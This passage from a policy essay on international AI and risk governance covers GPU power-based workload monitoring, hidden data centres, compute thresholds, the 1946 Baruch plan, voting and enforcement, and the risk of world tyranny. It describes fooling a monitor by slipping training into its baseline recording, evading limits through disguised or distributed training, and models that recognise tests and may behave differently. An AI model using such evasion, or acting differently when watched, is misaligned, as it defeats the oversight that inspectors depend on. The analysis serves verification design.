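One of the technical ideas now has experimental support. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned the patterns of two permitted activities, answering users' requests and sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a day-long test it detected all 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Unlike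 earlier detectors, it needed no examples of cheating. One of those earlier detectors caught only 43% of the training when the disguise was unfamiliar.

The weak point is the initial recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of disguised training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. Inspectors who tested it only with undisguised training would have found it working well. They would need to test it with disguised training too, and to distrust a monitor that never raises an alarm.

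Scale is another problem, since the experiment used one chip and a tiny model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run would trigger thousands of monitors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has yet tried this in a working data centre.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters inside the chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. States need not wait for them, because physical access can often replace missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could live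 on site, as they do at some nuclear plants. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let rivals confirm that they are off.

### Hidden data centres

Inspecting declared chips does not help if the forbidden work happens on undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a group of chips, but explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

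The last column of this table adds the time each site would need to reach the specimen mandate's limit of 10²⁶ operations if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

| H100-equivalents | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Huge power use and cooling plant, difficult to hide | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 9.5 months |
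| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

Satellite images can reveal data centres with around 10,000 or more AI chips. In one test, a program that searched these images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100 chips draw, and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A state determined to hide a larger site might also succeed, and they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

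Inspectors can use sales records to narrow the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unexplained, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. New chips should be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. If every new chip were registered, the hidden stock could not grow, and the chips in it would become outdated.

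Inspectors can roughly check the limit of 10²⁶ operations for now, because any single site small enough to escape notice would need many months or years to reach it. A developer might evade the limit by linking several small sites over the internet. Companies have already trained modest models this way, but it is unclear whether the method can keep pace with the most advanced models.

The table also suggests a deadline for inspectors. The IAEA allows itself a month because highly enriched uranium is close to being a weapon. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about the same time, so quarterly visits would come too late.

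### A fixed limit loses its meaning

The faster developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute, the sooner the AI limit becomes outdated. Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁵ operations today, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If training efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model will need a twenty-seventh as much compute in three years, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, which is far below the limit.

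A tripling is close to an older estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave a much higher best guess, a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at only 1.6, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60.

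| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 780 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 10 times | 10²² | 3 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1, in less than two days |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest holds the training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress. The highest tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. That is closer to what an inspector needs to know, because a developer evading the rules can use any method that saves compute, but it draws on few models and on benchmark scores that developers can inflate.

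The bottom rows are probably too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. It puts the total gain at perhaps 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, compared with an estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade for large runs. A tenfold yearly gain therefore may not hold down to three chips. But even the tripling would allow a site that fits in a shipping container to train a model that now takes thousands of chips.

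The authority could lower its limit every year to keep up. At Ho's rate, the specimen limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 10²³ within three years, which about 32 H100s could reach in 90 days. Many universities would then need a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to power 100 H100s. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at some 1,400 facilities. Spending one day at each data centre, only to check whether it held AI chips, could take up to about twice as many days.

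If the limit stayed the same, the authority would license more and more companies above it while missing dangerous models below it. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the biggest runs have probably already passed 10²⁶ operations. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need some limits on research, which could be difficult to verify.

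### Testing models and reporting incidents

If compute is becoming a less reliable measure of danger, the authority could test the models directly. Inspectors might measure, for instance, how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and require safeguards above a certain score. Such a test measures the danger more directly than compute does, and it stays valid as training gets cheaper.

Inspectors can test a model only after at least part of its training, and they find only the abilities they manage to draw out. Someone else may get more from the same model later. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, a short second round of training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and is too common for regulators to track. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the company released the same model they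 tested, without taking a copy of it.

Incident reports cost less and cover models in use. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But an empty report doesn't show whether a company had no incidents or hid them. The authority could compare reports with a random sample of a company's records and protect staff who contradict the reports. It should inspect a developer that has millions of users but reports no incidents for a year.

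Nuclear and AI inspection differ most after a violation. In 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Barnett argues that nobody could similarly prove that a dangerous model was gone. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a handful. A government that had deleted every copy would have no way to convince its rivals. An AI inspectorate therefore has to catch a forbidden training run before it ends.

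### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals for inspecting AI borrow from the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this or draw other lessons from nuclear history. The comparison holds best for physical inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, come from few suppliers and have both civilian and military uses. According to one of the 43 works, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI could become no harder than the nuclear checks states have already managed.

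The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for almost everything that happens after the chips arrive. Software is intangible and changes quickly, private companies lead AI development whereas governments led nuclear research, and chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima.

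Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails. In Hatz's view, it provides terms for discussing rivalry and deterrence, and shows the danger of plans that would lock in one country's lead. It also draws attention to bold proposals such as the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which held that inspection alone could not control atomic energy. The conclusion is favourable partly because Hatz included only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history. For an inspectorate, the most relevant lesson may be from Iraq. The IAEA gained the right to look beyond declared sites only after it had missed a weapons programme there, and the first thing AI inspectors miss might be a model that nobody can withdraw.

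A drafter should therefore match the rules for each risk to what inspectors can see. Emissions data are already good enough to support automatic penalties. For nuclear material, the Additional Protocol could be a condition of membership. A pathogen protocol would work better if it relied on purchase records and a right to investigate outbreaks quickly rather than on routine visits. The register of AI chips is the most urgent because it will be less useful the longer states delay it.

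| | Nuclear | Biological | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Weight and enrichment of declared material | Purchases, equipment and samples, seldom conclusive | Fuel use and gases in the air | Power use and data traffic of declared chips |
| Who checks | IAEA for civil material, nobody now for warheads | No standing inspectorate | Governments, expert reviewers and independent scientists | Companies and national regulators |
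| How soon a breach shows | Goal of one month for declared highly enriched uranium, often years for secret sites | Often only after an outbreak or a defection | Days or weeks for a large methane leak, a year or more for national totals | Seconds on one monitored chip, perhaps never at a hidden site |
| What the checks missed | Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991 | The Soviet programme, for more than 15 years | CFC-11 emissions, for more than five years | No record yet, because no international inspections have taken place |
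| Main weakness | States can shut inspectors out | Tiny amounts are enough, and the equipment has peaceful uses | No penalty follows | Compute needs fall, and finished models are easy to copy |

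## Who decides and who enforces: votes, vetoes and sanctions

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone then has to decide how to respond, and the violator may be one of the most powerful members. The specimen mandate allows fines and trade sanctions but does not specify who would vote to impose them. Governments came closest to settling this in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control.

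### The plan to own the danger

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to study how the world might control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work in about seven weeks. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, and the best known of them was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

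The consultants set out to design an inspection system but agreed unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Producing atomic power and producing bomb material involve many of the same steps, so a state that had promised not to build bombs could legally do most of the work. Inspectors would have to know the technology as well as the plant's own engineers did, because they couldn't look for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. The job would be mostly auditing and suspicion, which would put off good scientists. Each government would also fear that its rivals were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

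Their solution was to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium supply and every plant that could make bomb material, while countries could run safer reactors under licence. Inspection would then be much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The authority would have almost no force of its own. The consultants thought that a UN guard at its plants could be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no lead over rivals with similar plants on theirs. The consultants estimated that such a government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress). The plan left punishment to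 other governments, which could use that year's warning to prepare or to go to war.

Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived this idea of international control in 2024. For AI, it might mean a world body that owned the largest data centres. The 1946 plan was practical only because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Owning the chips would give less control over AI, because developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same ability. Even the 1946 plan contained a technical mistake. Its drafters hoped to "denature" reactor fuel to make it very hard to use in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not technically possible.

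### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch thought that a warning was too little. In a speech on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of five offences:

- having or using an atomic bomb illegally
- having or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
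- deliberately interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without its licence.

Under Baruch's plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable. The proposal also reversed American policy. The United States had supported the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, because it would not let other countries order its forces into a war. The speech was well received in public, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

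Other critics, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would already have collapsed, and the other members could go to war without the Council's permission. A vote making the war lawful would not make it easier to win. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that Baruch spent his effort on a strategically irrelevant point.

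### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a simple ban. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, adds that each state would have six months to pass laws punishing violations. Governments would thus have enforced the ban on themselves, and the Security Council veto would have stayed.

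The two governments also wanted to take the main steps in opposite orders.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First | Survey every country's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| Next | Transfer mines and plants to the authority | Destroy all existing bombs |
| Last | Stop making bombs and dispose of them | Set up international control |

Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and could still pull out. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that other countries were not building their own. The United States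 had also sent most of its army home, while the Soviet Union had kept a large one. American negotiators never said when the United States would give up its bombs, and in July 1946 it tested more of them at Bikini Atoll.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report that followed the American plan. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but insisted on keeping the veto over sanctions. Wu suggests that Baruch may have missed a chance to bargain over this difference. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council sent the problem back for more study. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended that November.

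### Whether any version could have passed

In *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996), Chace suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson's plan had succeeded. Wu criticises American officials for designing a technically sound system without asking what Moscow could accept, but doubts that either side could have made the necessary concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think better diplomacy would probably not have changed the result, and that a different one might have required Stalin's death in 1945 or superpowers with equal nuclear and conventional forces.

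Soviet documents mostly support the pessimists. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, shows that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and thought Stalin knew that Truman would not disarm either.

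One failure at the start of the Cold War is weak evidence about world authorities in general, but it is stronger evidence about the order of steps, because each government could see exactly when it would be weakest. Drafters can test a new treaty by asking, at each stage, which member would be worst off if the process stopped there. Keeping the stages balanced may be easier for AI than it was in 1946, because the United States and China both have frontier developers and could register their chips and pause their largest training runs on the same day.

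### Four ways to vote

| Design | Who can block action | Who can be overruled |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, with a two-thirds majority | Any 65 of the 193 UN members | Every great power |
| Weighted votes, with a two-thirds majority | States with more than a third of the weight | Any single state |
| Council with vetoes | Any permanent member | Every other state |
| Expert board with automatic triggers | Only a large vote to stop the penalty | Any state that the board finds in breach |

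Giving each state one vote treats governments as equals, which appeals to the small countries that a catastrophe would hit as hard as anyone. But the 129 least populous UN members, with only about 8% of the world's people, could pass a rule by a two-thirds vote, and the 65 smallest, with about 1%, could block one. Large countries will not accept this voting system on matters they consider vital. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it has not removed any warheads.

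Weighted votes are closer to the real distribution of power. The specimen mandate weights votes by population and economic output. If every state joined, China would have about 17% of the votes, the United States 15%, India 11% and Russia 2%, on recent figures. China and the United States together would fall just short of the third needed to block a new rule, so they would need an ally such as Russia or Japan. The nine nuclear states would have about half the votes, enough to block any addition to the mandate but not to pass one. Russia is the obvious problem, because few governments with thousands of warheads would let others vote on them in return for 2% of the votes.

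The majority required matters as much as the voting weights. Major decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone. If the specimen mandate used the same threshold, China would have a veto, and the United States would narrowly have one too. Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* goes further and would offer "AI superpowers" substantially more voting weight to persuade them to join a new AI body. Drafters who make such an offer should calculate which states could then block penalties against themselves.

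Supporters of a council with vetoes argue that vetoes keep the great powers in the organisation and stop it from voting for action that would put it at war with one of them. But vetoes also let the permanent members protect themselves and their allies. Removing the existing veto would take a UN Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. A new body could be set up without a veto, but those five states might then not join.

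An expert board with automatic triggers removes the need for a political vote during a crisis, because member states agree on the penalties in advance and a penalty takes effect once the board finds a breach. Baruch's list of offences could serve as a model, since most items are physical acts that inspectors could confirm. The main danger is a false alarm. If the board checked 200 sites every month, and each check had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly showing a breach, it would punish an innocent state about 2.4 times a year. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each result would reduce the rate to about once in 400 years, though two tests are seldom fully independent. Governments can also disable a board by refusing to appoint its members, as the United States did to the appeals court of the World Trade Organization.

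### What the Security Council has enforced

Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the best example of a rule that bound every state without a treaty or a vote in any national parliament. The UN Security Council adopted it unanimously, shortly after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. It required states to pass laws against private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, guard dangerous materials and control their export. Several governments objected that 15 states were making law for all the others. More than 180 governments have since reported on their laws at least once, but the committee that reads the reports has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

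The Council could already use the same method to make every country screen orders for synthetic DNA or register its AI chips. The five permanent members would have to agree, and Resolution 1540 suggests they might if the duties, like those in that resolution, concerned private groups and left the members' own arsenals alone. China also had a passage about intercepting shipments removed from Resolution 1540 before it would vote in favour.

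Iraq shows what the Council can do when those five agree. The Council imposed sanctions four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and authorised force that November. Sanctions continued after Iraq's defeat, alongside weapons inspections, and the armies that invaded in 2003 found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The policy succeeded, but ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly during nearly 13 years of sanctions. The 2003 invasion also showed the limits of the Council's power over its own members, because the United States and Britain attacked without its authorisation, claiming that Iraq still had such weapons.

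The Security Council failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program even when its members agreed. It repeatedly tightened sanctions by unanimous vote between 2006 and 2017, but North Korea carried out six nuclear tests in that period. That unanimity ended in 2022, when China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations.

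The Council tried an automatic trigger with Iran. When it lifted most sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it added a "snapback" rule. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no veto could block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite opposition from Russia and China. The procedure worked as intended, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and China went on buying Iranian oil. Even when an automatic trigger can guarantee a legal decision, its effect depends on the states that have to carry it out.

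### Coercing a nuclear power

The Security Council has never authorised force against a state that had nuclear weapons. An all-risk authority would also be unable to coerce the countries that matter most to its work. All nine nuclear states could threaten to retaliate, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier AI developers. The authority could therefore apply its strictest rules only to less dangerous countries.

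To coerce powerful states such as the United States or China, the authority would need its own forces or reliable control over other countries' forces. The UN Charter planned to use national forces. States were supposed to sign agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal, but the great powers could not agree on the size and make-up of the force, and no state has ever signed one. Forces of its own would be enormously expensive, and the specimen mandate's whole yearly budget would cover less than half a day of US military spending. An authority strong enough to defeat the United States or China would also be strong enough to rule everyone else, so it could replace one existential risk with another, permanent tyranny.

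Private companies make enforcement even harder. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), international organisations such as the UN are poorly suited to having companies participate directly, and often strongly oppose it. The authority would probably have to punish an AI developer through its home government, which might depend on that developer for its army or its economy.

### Substitutes for force

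Trade penalties have the longest record. In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 sanctions campaigns at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only modest changes. Other scholars think the true share is much lower. Great powers can withstand heavy economic penalties. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded with tariffs of 125%. Within about five weeks, both governments had cut them by 115 percentage points. A 5-point penalty, like the one suggested earlier for each risk, would therefore not stop a great power from doing something it considered vital, but it might persuade one to admit an inspector or correct a report.

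Controlling the chip supply is more precise, because it withholds what a violator needs. Exporting countries set a precedent when they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test in 1974. The group made it harder to buy equipment for a bomb, but in 2008 it exempted India under American pressure. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Less than a year later, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. China can also retaliate. When it restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production.

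A chip embargo is also one-sided, because the United States and its allies control the most important steps of production. They can use one against China, but nobody can easily use one against the United States. The Netherlands is best placed to do so, since a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it is hard to imagine the Dutch government cutting off the country that guarantees its defence. China would have good reason to see such a system as an American weapon, as it saw the tariffs.

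Mutual deterrence needs no central force, and the 1946 plan relied on a version of it by spreading plants among rivals. Fear of retaliation has probably helped to prevent a nuclear war since 1949, though luck may have played a part. Deterrence works less well at stopping states from developing a technology. Around 2010, a computer virus that experts attribute to the United States and Israel destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's enrichment centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. States could threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres in the same way, but a threat cannot deter an accident, and a government might mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a war.

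Offering benefits to members has worked better than its reputation suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members help with civil nuclear power, although American defence guarantees and pressure probably did more to restrain countries such as South Korea. The Montreal Protocol paid developing countries to replace the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A global authority could offer members vaccines, access to advanced chips or a share in a joint AI laboratory, and suspend these benefits after a violation. Such benefits are worth least to countries that already have the technology, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not disarmed.

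The specimen mandate has no penalty clause, but a drafter could write one that combines several of these tools. Once two independent tests had shown a breach, the offender would lose its membership benefits. A tariff of 5 points would follow after 30 days unless members with two-thirds of the voting weight voted to stop it. The nine nuclear states together could not reach two-thirds. Heavier penalties would need a separate vote. Each government would still collect the tariff itself, so the first sign of failure would be members that voted for a penalty but did not collect the tariff at customs.

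## The danger of concentrating power, and how to weigh it

Members that refuse to collect a tariff weaken the authority, but their ability to refuse also limits its power. If no state could disobey, whoever controlled the authority could rule everyone, and the result might be permanent, worldwide tyranny. A drafter therefore has to compare the risk the authority would add with the risk it would take away.

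### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case against world government on these grounds in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour, usually through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. In the 20th century they killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan asks whether it was luck that the main ones did not last long.

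Caplan argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended because new leaders changed course, not because its policies failed. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Gorbachev began reforms that ran out of control, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets after Mao's death. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because Germany lost the war.

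Caplan argues that the new leaders softened mainly because senior officials could see for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its rivals can overthrow it at little risk.

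A world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would see no better society elsewhere, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even help it survive, because a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on dangerous change. Caplan also lists technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose doubters inside the party and treatments that keep a dictator alive. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds AI to the list. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police, and the system could keep pursuing the dictator's goals long after the dictator died.

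The historical evidence is thin. Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as basically one observation. North Korea is also an awkward case, because its regime has survived nearly eighty years and two successions beside a much richer and freer neighbour. *Singleton*, an outline for research on world government, draws more hopeful conclusions from an informal look at the same history. It says that dictatorships don't seem very stable, and that severe turns for the worse seem unlikely after a regime's first few generations of leaders. But it also concedes that history has no good example of a large, modern democracy cut off from the world, which is what a democratic world government would be.

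Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

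The last two estimates differ by a factor of 250, so nearly all the danger Caplan sees comes from political unification. The figures also imply that Caplan gave the world at most a 20% chance of uniting under one government, since a higher chance would push the overall figure above 5%. These figures are one economist's guesses. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that the scenario was worth thinking about but that he had never lost sleep over it.

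80,000 Hours puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism over the next century at about 0.3%, multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. The two guesses are close, but neither is based on measurement. Caplan also leaves out ordinary authoritarian regimes, which don't try to control every part of life. These have lasted longer than totalitarian ones, partly because many keep their citizens reasonably prosperous and have less to fear from comparison with other countries. A worldwide regime of that kind might be just as hard to remove, so the risk of permanent tyranny could be higher than either estimate.

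### From fear of catastrophe to a world state

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. In one of his scenarios, governments tire of negotiating environmental problems one at a time, so they sign a single treaty covering all of them and put economic pressure on countries that stay out. An agency able to carry out such a treaty would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. The climate item in the specimen mandate carries the same danger because it includes permits for national emissions.

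Caplan also argues that totalitarianism becomes more likely when large movements believe that a grave danger demands great sacrifices. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, makes a similar claim in religious terms. In a 2025 interview quoted by the columnist d'Ancona, he called one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks and said that the Antichrist would come to power by stoking fear of them. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist as a type of ruler who seeks a single world state, with Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples. In a later essay in the religious journal *First Things*, Thiel portrays a leader obsessed with peace who talks about safety and builds harmonised regulations. Fortune (2026) responded that this description exactly matches the people who want to regulate Thiel.

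Thiel's investments are a reason for suspicion, but they don't make the claim false. History supports about half of it, since frightened governments do seize emergency powers but usually keep them for themselves. Fear of the atomic bomb did not persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to share control of it in 1946. During Covid-19, governments closed their borders, and they still haven't finished the Pandemic Agreement. The slow misuse of an emergency clause therefore seems more likely than a sudden rush into a world state.

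New Humanist notes Thiel's stake in AI companies but also takes the warning about fear seriously. It suggests that democratic laws on AI should be open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The European Union's AI Act does well on most of these points, but it has periodic reviews instead of firm expiry dates. The specimen mandate handles expiry better, but its scope is less limited because clause 5 lets an expert panel suspend any activity for 90 days.

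Even supporters of world government worry about who would control it. In *What Could Go Wrong?* (2022), a late chapter of *Planet in Peril*, Bess warns that one nation or group of nations could capture the federation. The result might be an Orwellian superstate or, if others fought back, a planetary civil war that could bring back the nuclear danger the federation was meant to end. Bess also considers other failures, in which the world legislature deadlocks as the UN did in the Cold War, or people respond to severe climate change by retreating into regional enclaves. In those cases the authority would prevent very little, though it would not become a tyranny. Bess's remedy is constant vigilance, which would be hard to write into a treaty.

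Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, are more concerned about the experts who decide what counts as a catastrophe. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of beliefs: that technology should carry people beyond their biological limits, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. They read Bostrom's early account as implying that humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress. Few people would class that outcome with extinction, but a panel that did might treat a ban on some technology as a threat to humanity, even if the public supported the ban.

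Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative belief may still be true. Their criticism also barely weakens the case for the specimen's annex, because a pandemic kills people whatever their philosophy. It applies more strongly to clause 1, which protects "humanity's prospects" without saying who decides what those are. Cremer and Kemp expect much wider agreement about extinction, so a drafter could limit the binding powers to risks of extinction and worldwide collapse. The drafter could also require a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, to approve every addition to the annex, partly to slow the authority down.

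### Capture by companies, and mistakes that nobody corrects

Companies could capture the authority even if no tyrant did. AI developers know more about their models than inspectors do, and they can offer inspectors better-paid jobs. Under the specimen mandate, their licence fees would also pay part of the authority's costs. The largest developers might welcome strict licence requirements, because smaller competitors could not afford to meet them.

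The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the danger of relying on a single regulator. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. Foreign regulators could act first because they didn't need American permission. If a single world regulator had approved the plane, no other regulator would have had the power to overrule it.

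Dictatorships have the same weakness in an extreme form. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. Such states are worse at foreseeing disasters, though Caplan thinks they can be better at dealing with the ones they take seriously. An all-risk authority could make similar mistakes without frightening anyone. If it required every AI developer to use the same safety method, nobody would be using a different one that might reveal a flaw in it. A simple remedy is to make the authority's rules a minimum, so that national regulators can set stricter ones and publish their reasons.

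### Power outside the authority

Supporters of a world authority reply that power may become concentrated anyway. A company or government with a large enough lead in AI might overcome the foreign rivals, domestic resistance and succession problems that have brought down dictators until now. The heads of AI companies seem to believe that their competitors could do this. According to New Humanist, Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of wanting "one mind to rule the world", and he now says his own company can be trusted to build superintelligence.

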